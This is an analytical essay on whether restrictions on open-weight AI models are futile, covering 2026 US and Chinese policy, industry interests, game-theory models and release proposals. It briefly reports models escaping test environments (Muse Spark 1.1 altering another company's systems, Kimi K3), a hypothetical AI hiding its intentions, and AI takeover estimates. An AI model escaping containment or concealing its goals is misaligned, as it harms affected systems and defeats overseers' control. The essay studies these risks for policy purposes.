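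The signatories come closest to the futility claim in their passage on security. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models of comparable ability in a world where attackers use advanced AI. This assumes that attackers will have such models whatever the US government does. They also warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", which implies that the work would continue in another country.

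The letter's argument depends little on either passage, and its policy section suggests the opposite. The signatories write that a strong AI ecosystem "is not a foregone conclusion" and ask for public investment in computing, shared data and evaluation tools. They want the government to help open models succeed, which would be unnecessary if open models were bound to spread at the same speed without help. They may well think that diffusion abroad is certain but American leadership is not, which would be consistent. But they write much more about the benefits of open models than about the pointlessness of restricting them.

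Anthropic didn't sign. Dario Amodei replied a few days later in a post for the company, denying that it had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would be futile against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

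Unlike most defenders of open weights, Amodei thinks governments can still affect what reaches the public. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The main purpose of chip controls would be to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, which worries him most, but they would also make it harder to train models in places American law can't reach. He admits that testing would work only if other countries, including China, took part.

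He also disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to produce at best. He wants testing to settle such questions before release.

People in both camps can therefore believe that a ban would be futile. Amodei and Zuckerberg agree that restricting the use of foreign open models wouldn't solve the problem they care about, but Amodei wants stricter controls on chips and mandatory testing, while Zuckerberg wants fewer obstacles for open developers. Their disagreement has more to do with how dangerous the models are and which part of the supply chain a government can control.

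### What Washington decided

After the outcry from the industry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it hadn't added Chinese open-model companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, over the distillation accusations. In November Reuters described a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support inside the administration.

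These accounts attribute Washington's restraint to a wish not to slow American innovation, pressure from large companies, and relations with China, whose leader was due to visit in September. Officials may also have thought that a ban would fail, but no official in these reports names that as the reason. Of the reported motives, the July letter directly encouraged only the fear of slowing innovation.

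The government did restrict its own use of DeepSeek. On 24 July, the day the letter came out, the Department of Homeland Security signed an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party services built on its models. The department published the order only on 19 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a commentary that mocks the order as a procurement notice. Private companies could still use DeepSeek. Two House committee chairmen are investigating companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere.

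Washington's most forceful action was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, against Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries, which the existing ban on selling the chips had not covered. The Associated Press reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

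Officials who considered the spread of AI unstoppable would have had little reason to write that rule. It doesn't mention model weights, but if it works, it will limit the training of the Chinese models that Americans later download. Whether it will work is uncertain. Freedom Bunker cites a report in The Information that Huawei engineers have long been stationed at DeepSeek's offices, and that Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of its supply of its next training chip in 2027. People who call restrictions on weights futile can say the same about restrictions on chips, and the evidence on chips will take years to arrive.

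### A fight that Scott Alexander expects to lose

Scott Alexander has said more plainly than any company or official that he is acting on a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that AI safety advocates shouldn't campaign for restrictions on open weights now. He writes that the coalition for open models is strong and convinced it is right, so fighting it on the "doomed battlefield of preemptive action" would use up the advocates' political capital and still fail.

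He expects politics to stop the spread of open models. He predicts that criminals will use an open model for hacking that does billions of dollars in damage, or that someone will kill a few people in an AI-assisted anthrax attack, and that the government will then panic and ban open weights. In his view, governments hate preparing for threats but overreact once harm has occurred, so advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning, above all a superintelligent AI that would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

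Predicting that diffusion is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If everyone who favours a restriction decides it can't succeed, nobody campaigns for it and it fails. Alexander says he knows of no AI safety organisation that makes open weights central to its work, and that most have stayed neutral. He doesn't claim they all share his reasoning, and some may have other priorities.

He might stay neutral even if he became more optimistic about winning, because he gives other reasons for his neutrality. He thinks open models have real benefits, and that their defenders deserve a chance to prove that AI can protect people as well as endanger them. He also expects the early harms to be limited, because non-state bioterrorism has usually killed nobody, and AI that made such attacks twice as effective would cause a small disaster long before a large one. His general rule is that advocates should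 demand early action only when waiting for the first harm would be too late.

Alexander raises the best objection himself. Bioterrorist attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that AI might make a very large attack possible before a small one had served as a warning. He thinks hacking would alarm the public soon enough. But a ban adopted after the first disaster can't undo earlier releases, so waiting does little harm only if the models released in the meantime aren't dangerous enough to matter.

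The events of July 2026 support his reading of the politics. The administration retreated even though a strong new Chinese model had given it a reason to act, it had officials who wanted to, and, according to the New York Times, two leading AI companies were pushing for restrictions. But the plan it retreated from targeted Chinese companies, and the companies that defeated the plan had a large financial interest in doing so. A requirement to test all the most capable models before release might meet less resistance, and Amodei thinks there is close to a consensus on one.

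### Interest as the rival explanation

Many observers think the arguments on both sides mostly disguise financial interests. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the July dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the interests of those who opposed a ban. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models. Replit, which sells an AI coding service but doesn't train its own models, gets cheaper models and welcomes the pressure on prices. OpenAI may fear that if the government bans some models, it will start deciding which others companies can sell.

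Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) adds that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that all the model developers among them already published weights. Unlike Google and Amazon, customers who run open models on their own machines don't design their own chips, so many buy from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had estimated in January that a quarter of all AI output came from open models.

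The companies that favour restrictions have interests too. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House adviser David Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain safety rules that keep out their competitors. Artzi himself says that academics like him depend on open models for research.

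Commercial interest explains the first list of signatories better than belief in inevitability does, but it explains OpenAI's signature less well. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described OpenAI as warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, yet it also signed the letter. A commercial motive could explain either signing or refusing, so it doesn't tell us much about why OpenAI signed.

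A financial motive also doesn't exclude a sincere belief. Replit could save money with Kimi K3 and be right that a ban wouldn't keep the model from criminals. In the model at the start of this section, a company's financial interest makes its belief that others will publish irrelevant only if $B$ is larger than $H$. A company that profits moderately from publishing and worries somewhat about misuse might need both the profit and the belief to go ahead. Altman's remark that the Chinese models were a factor but not the only one fits this case, although companies rarely reveal enough to estimate $B$ or $H$.

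Artzi raises a problem for the claim that diffusion is inevitable. Volunteers can maintain open-source software because labour is the main cost, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy, so someone has to pay for each new open model. If the funders are companies seeking chip sales, customers or investors, or a government that treats AI as a strategic industry, open releases will continue for as long as those funders think them worthwhile, and their view can change quickly, as Meta's did.

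### Beijing's choice

The Chinese state may be the most important funder of open models. Americans who call restriction futile usually mean that Chinese companies will publish strong models whatever Washington does, so their claim depends on a decision by Beijing. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy is behind the rise of the country's open-model developers, though he stresses that outsiders can't tell how much state support they receive. He thinks that policy might decide the contest.

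On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about how quickly AI was advancing. The Wire China, a business magazine, reports that open weights have suited both China's AI industry and Beijing so far, but that limits may now be necessary. The export controls Thorbecke discusses would be one way to impose them.

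Chinese commentators argue that American restrictions are futile. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts say that a ban would expose weaknesses in the American industry and wouldn't halt China's progress. They may be right about China's progress, since a ban on American use doesn't stop anyone in China from training a model. But that doesn't mean Chinese companies will keep publishing their models.

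If Beijing did impose limits, developers elsewhere would immediately lose the strongest open models. Artificial Analysis scores Nvidia's largest open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 47.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 53.9, according to Tom's Hardware. American companies might then publish better models to fill the gap, or they might lose their main reason to publish, because Altman's stated fear of a world built on Chinese open models would no longer apply.

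### How much did the belief cause?

The strongest evidence comes from Altman and Alexander, who each said that what they expected others to do influenced their own decisions. OpenAI had released closed models for years before the Chinese models appeared, which makes Altman's statement more believable. But his expectation was at least as much about market influence as about the futility of holding back, and it led OpenAI to publish models that its own researchers thought added little to the danger. Alexander's expectation was about a political campaign, and he had other reasons for staying out of it.

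The effect on governments is harder to judge, because an argument can change a decision even if the people making the argument don't believe it. Nvidia might oppose restrictions to protect its sales, and its argument might still convince an official. The result of Biggs's test would then depend on whether the official would have acted differently without hearing it. The officials who shelved the 2025 and 2026 proposals haven't published their deliberations, and the reported reasons would have been enough without the futility claim.

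An experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers could show some policymakers or AI staff the argument that diffusion is unstoppable, show others the evidence that followers took 23 months to match GPT-3, and then ask both groups whether they would support delaying a release. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence shows that belief in inevitable diffusion has contributed to at least one open release, but commercial and national interests are enough to explain most of the others.

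## Is restraint by one developer pointless if others will release?

A developer with no commercial reason to publish a model could still conclude that holding it back achieves nothing. If an equivalent model will reach the same people anyway, and a choice should be judged by the difference it makes, then publishing does no harm. It might even do some good if a careful developer's model replaces a careless one's. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, and arms dealers and weapons scientists have long reasoned the same way.

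The argument is strongest when a comparable open model already exists. Thinking Machines, the American company that distilled one open Qwen model into another, has since published the weights of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. It concluded that the release added little risk because people could already download models at least as strong in dangerous fields. It considered this comparison important but not sufficient, and also checked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio might make harmful abilities easier to use.

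The futility claim, by contrast, rests on a forecast of other companies' decisions, and those companies may be making the same forecast.

### Glover's bandits and Parfit's torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. In the first week, each bandit eats one villager's bowl of beans. In the second week, each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover held that when tiny contributions add up to a harm, each contributor is responsible for a share of the total, which here is one lunch per bandit, the same as in the first week.

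Derek Parfit used a harsher version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns up the pain on that victim's machine in a thousand tiny steps. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but the victims end up in the same agony as before. Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" acted just as wrongly as they had originally.

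Open releases differ from both examples because one release may be enough. Once a model that can build cyberattacks is public, a second one with the same abilities adds much less. In another of Parfit's cases, which is closer to this one, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither gunman alone changed the outcome, but Parfit thought an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Courts reach a similar result when they hold every asbestos mine liable for the same worker's cancer.

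Glover also argued that people who claim to make no difference often overlook side effects. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking part once may make it easier to take part again. Where there are no side effects, he was wary of refusing on principle. He discussed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's idea that a lie may come to dominate the world, "but not through me", and worried that someone who lives by this idea may care too much about their own virtue.

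For AI developers, the side effects matter most. Parfit's argument gives a reason to blame every company that publishes a dangerous model, but a hospital under attack is no safer if four companies published such a model instead of five. Whether one developer's restraint protects anyone depends on what the others do and whether its restraint influences them.

### Five developers and a sixth

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how much expectations can matter. Suppose that five developers can each train a model with the same dangerous ability, and each decides independently whether to publish it. If each publishes with probability $p$, the chance of at least one release is

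$$1-(1-p)^5$$

If all five companies think diffusion is certain, they see little point in holding back, and each publishes with probability 0.6. That probability falls to 0.05 if they all expect restraint. It isn't zero because a company may still misjudge its model or badly need attention.

| What the developers expect | Chance that each releases | Chance of at least one release | The same chance if one of the five certainly holds back |
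|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion is certain | 0.6 | 99% | 97% |
| Others will hold back | 0.05 | 23% | 19% |

Each belief is roughly borne out, although the technology and the number of developers are the same in both cases.

One company's choice also matters far more when the others are likely to hold back. If the other companies think diffusion is certain, publishing raises the chance of diffusion from 97% to 100%. If they expect restraint, publishing raises it from 19% to 100%. The developer in the earlier example, which expected 100 units of harm and counted only the harm it added, would publish for any gain above about 3 units in the first case, but only for a gain above about 81 in the second. If it stood to gain 30, its decision would depend entirely on what it expected the other four to do.

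The expectation of restraint is also more fragile than the belief that diffusion is certain, which events would almost never contradict. Developers face the same choice with each new generation of models. If a single release is enough to end confidence in restraint, the chance that this confidence survives three generations is $0.774^3$, or about 46%, and the chance that it survives five is 28%.

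If a sixth developer joins them and publishes regardless of what the others do, the chance of at least one release is 100% whether the other five expect diffusion or restraint. The futility claim is then true, but by Biggs's test it isn't self-fulfilling, because the outcome would be the same whatever anyone believed.

### Does any developer release regardless?

Until recently, the obvious candidates for the sixth developer were Chinese companies, but in autumn 2026 several of them began to hold back. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot weakened the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi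 K3.1 Pro but still planned to publish its weights.

DeepSeek has gone further on paper. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes a DeepSeek document that covers four dangers: cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may keep the weights closed unless its own analysis documents a safety margin. Outsiders can't check an internal analysis, and Chinese developers have published little evidence of this kind. According to the report, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

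The companies changed course after China's Ministry of Commerce drafted a ban in October on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson add that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on overseas deployment. Companies that seemed ready to publish regardless of what their American rivals did may therefore still respond to pressure from Beijing. That weakens the case for treating any of them as the sixth developer, though Beijing could withdraw the draft and the companies could go back to publishing everything.

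Partial restraint may also achieve less than it seems to. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a model's training, and the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. A capability can evidently survive an attempt to remove it, though one benchmark doesn't prove that the model is nearly as dangerous as Mythos 5.

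The sixth developer could also be any company with enough chips, Chinese or not. Meta has already promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a definition of a collective action problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Two simple games fit this definition, and they differ in whether a developer would still want to defect if it trusted its rivals to cooperate.

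One developer's restraint would be pointless in a prisoner's dilemma. The game is named after a story in which two prisoners would both get short sentences if they stayed silent, but each does better by betraying the other. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a hare if he expects the other to leave. The table shows one developer's payoff in each game, and higher numbers are better for that developer.

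| The developer's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, rival releases | Stag hunt, rival holds back | Stag hunt, rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Release | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, releasing gives a developer more whatever its rival does, so both release and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Assuring each developer that the other will hold back wouldn't change this. In the stag hunt, holding back is best if the rival also holds back. If $q$ is the chance that it will, holding back yields $4q$ on average and releasing yields $3q + (1-q)$, so a developer should hold back when $q$ is above one half.

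More rivals make that condition harder to meet. If a release by any one of four rivals would spoil the arrangement, each must be about 84% likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all four do. With nine rivals, each must be about 93% likely to hold back.

The claim that restraint is futile can be self-fulfilling only if developers are in something like a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it expected the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would release whatever they expected others to do, unless their gains or losses changed. The five-developer model is a kind of stag hunt for companies with a moderate amount to gain. A company that earns its money by selling access to its best model is in neither game, because it already benefits from withholding the weights.

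Which game fits probably depends on the capability. A developer that publishes a strong general model gains users and attention even if nobody else publishes. That looks like a prisoner's dilemma if the model is dangerous, but there is no dilemma if it's harmless. Few legitimate customers need a model that can attack a power grid. Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' offensive skills and still published the models, which suggests that publishing those skills was worth little to them. A stag hunt seems to fit dangerous abilities of this kind better. But the companies also expected an export ban, so they may have held back to avoid trouble with the government rather than because they expected their rivals to do the same.

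Even in a stag hunt, information alone may not create enough trust. Zilan Qian, a GovAI researcher, asked people in Washington how large America's lead over China would have to be before the US could safely slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer, although evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind. Qian thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological. If no evidence can make a country trust its rival enough to cooperate, it will act as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

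### Bostrom on openness and the option to pause

A release can also make it harder for other developers to be careful, even when it gives the public nothing new. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was concerned with the race to build superintelligent AI. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and scientific ideas promptly. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

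He considers a developer that needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place, possibly to a less careful team. A large enough group of competitors will probably include at least one that skips the safety work, and having more competitors also makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait.

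A safety method that makes an AI less effective raises the same problem. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that handicap for a while, but one in a close race couldn't.

Today's leads are short by the standard of his example. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks after about three months, and open models trail the closed frontier by roughly four to six months on general benchmarks. In an essay Qian quotes, Dario Amodei similarly writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries.

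Open weights give others the benefit of the computing that went into pretraining, which Bostrom's shared algorithms don't, but they reveal less about how the developer trained the model. So far they seem to have added competitors more than they have shortened the lag, since four open developers were within two points of each other by February 2026. The increase in competitors is the part of Bostrom's argument that bears most directly on coordination, and a developer that looks only at what its model lets users do will miss this drawback.

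His conclusions are more mixed than this argument suggests. He thought a developer's choice to be somewhat more open about basic research would probably be beneficial in the short and medium term. He also favoured openness about safety methods and goals. A closer race would make it less likely that one small group controlled the benefits of advanced AI, and preventing such control was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI.

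### What a delay is worth

The five-developer model covers whether someone will publish, but not when. If each developer independently has the same chance of publishing every month, and would take 20 months on average, the first release arrives after about $20/5 = 4$ months. If some developers never publish and $n$ remain willing to, the average wait is about $20/n$ months.

| Developers that hold back | Average wait for the first release | Months added by the latest to join |
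|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | |
| One | 5 months | 1 |
| Two | 6.7 months | 1.7 |
| Three | 10 months | 3.3 |
| Four | 20 months | 10 |

Restraint by one developer delays the release by a month, even when another developer is certain to publish eventually. Each additional developer that holds back adds a longer delay than the one before, and four together delay the release by 16 months. Restraint therefore can't prevent the capability from spreading in this case, but it does delay the spread unless the developer that will publish can do so immediately.

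How much a one-month delay matters depends on how long defenders need. If they need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a release after four months leaves them exposed for two. If one developer's restraint delays the release to five months, they are exposed for only one, half as long. If they need three years, the same delay shortens the exposure from 32 months to 31. Cybersecurity is sometimes like the first case, while developing a vaccine or a better system for controlling pandemics is closer to the second.

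Some biological defences could be quicker. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that companies making DNA to order screen the sequences and verify their customers. He thinks this could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs make known biological weapons, though not from models advanced enough to help design new ones.

Thinking Machines proposes a staged release that makes use of the delay. Trusted defenders get access first so they can repair their systems, as the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted researchers can study its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before the company considers publishing the weights. The company can stop at any stage, and can publish the model later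 if better defences have made it less dangerous.

The proposal leaves hard questions open, and Thinking Machines acknowledges several of them. It hasn't settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. Each group of defenders given access also adds people who might misuse or leak the model. A delay helps only the defenders who have access, so a small hospital without an invitation can't use the model to protect itself in the meantime.

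### Why more restraint might be a mistake

Even if believing that restraint is futile weakens it, people shouldn't necessarily try to strengthen it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of harm that less burdensome measures can't prevent. Otherwise, the article argues, people would have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". With open weights, a hospital can keep its data to itself, and a regulator can look for hidden faults before anyone relies on a model.

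This case for openness is hard to reconcile with the futility claim, because restrictions can't produce digital feudalism if capabilities spread whatever governments do. AI Frontiers avoids the contradiction by stating that open alternatives aren't inevitable, since frontier models cost so much to train that only a few companies can afford to give them away. Its case for open releases depends on the view that restrictions could work.

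Some of its evidence is out of date. Its claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages dates from August 2025. Since then, Mythos Preview has completed simulated attacks on company networks, and according to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike's finding shows that criminals use open models, but not that they would have failed without them.

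The technology industry's July 2026 letter on open weights adds that closed models aren't inherently safe, because someone can breach them. That is true, but a thief still has to succeed in stealing a closed model's weights, while an open release gives the weights to everyone at once.

Greenblatt's argument is more surprising. He thinks open models that could help amateurs make biological weapons would cause many deaths but might still be worth having. He estimates they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models were kept closed behind good safeguards. In most years there would be no extra deaths, but there would be a slightly higher chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he puts at about 30 million deaths. An extra 0.1% chance a year would add 30,000 deaths a year on average. He thinks the increase would be somewhat larger than that, and that one attack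 might inspire others.

He accepts this harm because he is more worried about later AI systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain models and examine their internal workings, which he thinks could reduce those dangers. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

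The result depends heavily on that estimate. With 8 billion people, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open weights would offset 100,000 deaths a year if each year's releases reduced the later danger by about one part in 16,000. If the danger were a thousand times smaller, each year's releases would have to remove about 6% of it, which is much harder to believe.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases. He calls them a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish one without an impartial outside decision. He also writes that the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

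A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that safety research needs the largest open models, writing that researchers had barely used DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and mostly worked with smaller models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. *Position* (2025) uses a similar idea to argue that governments should require frontier labs to publish small "analog" versions of their large models, which would give outside researchers something realistic to study while the frontier weights stayed closed. If small models serve most research purposes, Greenblatt loses much of his reason for tolerating dangerous releases.

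Some people hope that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, but Bostrom points out that systems copied from the same template might all share the same flaw. Open releases could make shared flaws more likely, since 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen.

### Who would collective restraint have to bind?

Each additional developer that holds back adds more delay than the last, so proposals for restraint work best when they cover every developer capable of the dangerous release. They don't need to cover the thousands of others who fine-tune small models.

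*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) applies that principle through tiers. Government AI safety institutes would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, because formal international standards take too long to write. Developers could publish the weights of models below the thresholds. If a model above them had clear scientific value, the developer would share it only with researchers whose credentials it had checked, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to publish under any tier.

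Özcan and colleagues describe what happens without a common standard. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it might help people make weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues concede, general benchmarks don't measure the risk that worried Anthropic, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous. But if it had been, no rule would have stopped DeepSeek from releasing it.

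A tier system would have to bind every developer able to train a model in the upper tiers, including Chinese developers. Licence terms can't do this. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models despite a ban on military use. Checking researchers' credentials isn't reliable either, as the leak of Meta's original LLaMA showed.

Governments could also require the same tests of open and closed models before release. Anthropic supports this and says the tests would have to be global. By contrast, under a framework that the White House showed to AI companies in August 2026, only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities are supposed to go to the government for testing, and submission is voluntary. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities improve, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). *White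 House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes the exemption. The White House hasn't published the framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

Because open models are exempt, the tests apply where they do least to slow the spread of AI through open releases, since most of the companies covered wouldn't have published their weights anyway. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* uses Meta as an example. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, as an open model, which would be exempt. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, although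 it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

To slow the spread of dangerous open models, testing would have to cover Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines and any other American company that publishes the weights of strong models, as well as their Chinese rivals. Testing closed models would still be useful, partly because developers who are behind train their own models on the outputs of closed ones. A test restrains a developer only if failing it has consequences, and a voluntary scheme may impose none.

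The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain that would make releases collective. Leading American labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American models, which they can't do when releases are occasional and voluntary. The think tank admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish, and not give away the labs' trade secrets.

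The bargain would bind only the American labs that want the exemption. It might change which open models people use, which has some value. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. A safer default would do less to stop determined attackers, because they can easily remove a published model's refusals. If the bargain succeeded, it would also give followers stronger models to build on and could push Chinese developers to publish better ones. It is a plan for competing in open weights, and its independent evaluations are the only part that would restrain anyone.

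The antitrust exemption could matter more for restraint than the schedule. Companies that agree not to sell something can look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. According to an analysis in Lawfare, one way labs could cooperate is by agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only already public models, possibly to avoid attention from regulators. An exemption limited to safety agreements could let American labs promise each other to wait, without any duty to publish.

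The White House Accord of September 2026 is the closest thing to a collective promise so far. Six leading American companies agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it.

A single treaty may not be necessary. China's draft export ban would apply to Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, which publish the strongest open models. American tests could apply to Meta, Nvidia and the other American publishers if Washington dropped the exemption. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out safety measures for developers of open and closed models to take before release, and the French company Mistral has reportedly committed to it. Together, these rules could cover nearly every company now able to publish near the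 frontier.

The American and Chinese governments would then face a stag hunt of their own. Beijing has little reason to hold back Chinese models if American companies take their place in the market, and Washington has little reason to test American open models strictly if untested Chinese ones remain free to download. Each would need a way to check that the other was enforcing its rules. Published weights make part of this easy, because anyone can download a model and test what it can do, but by then it's too late to stop that release.
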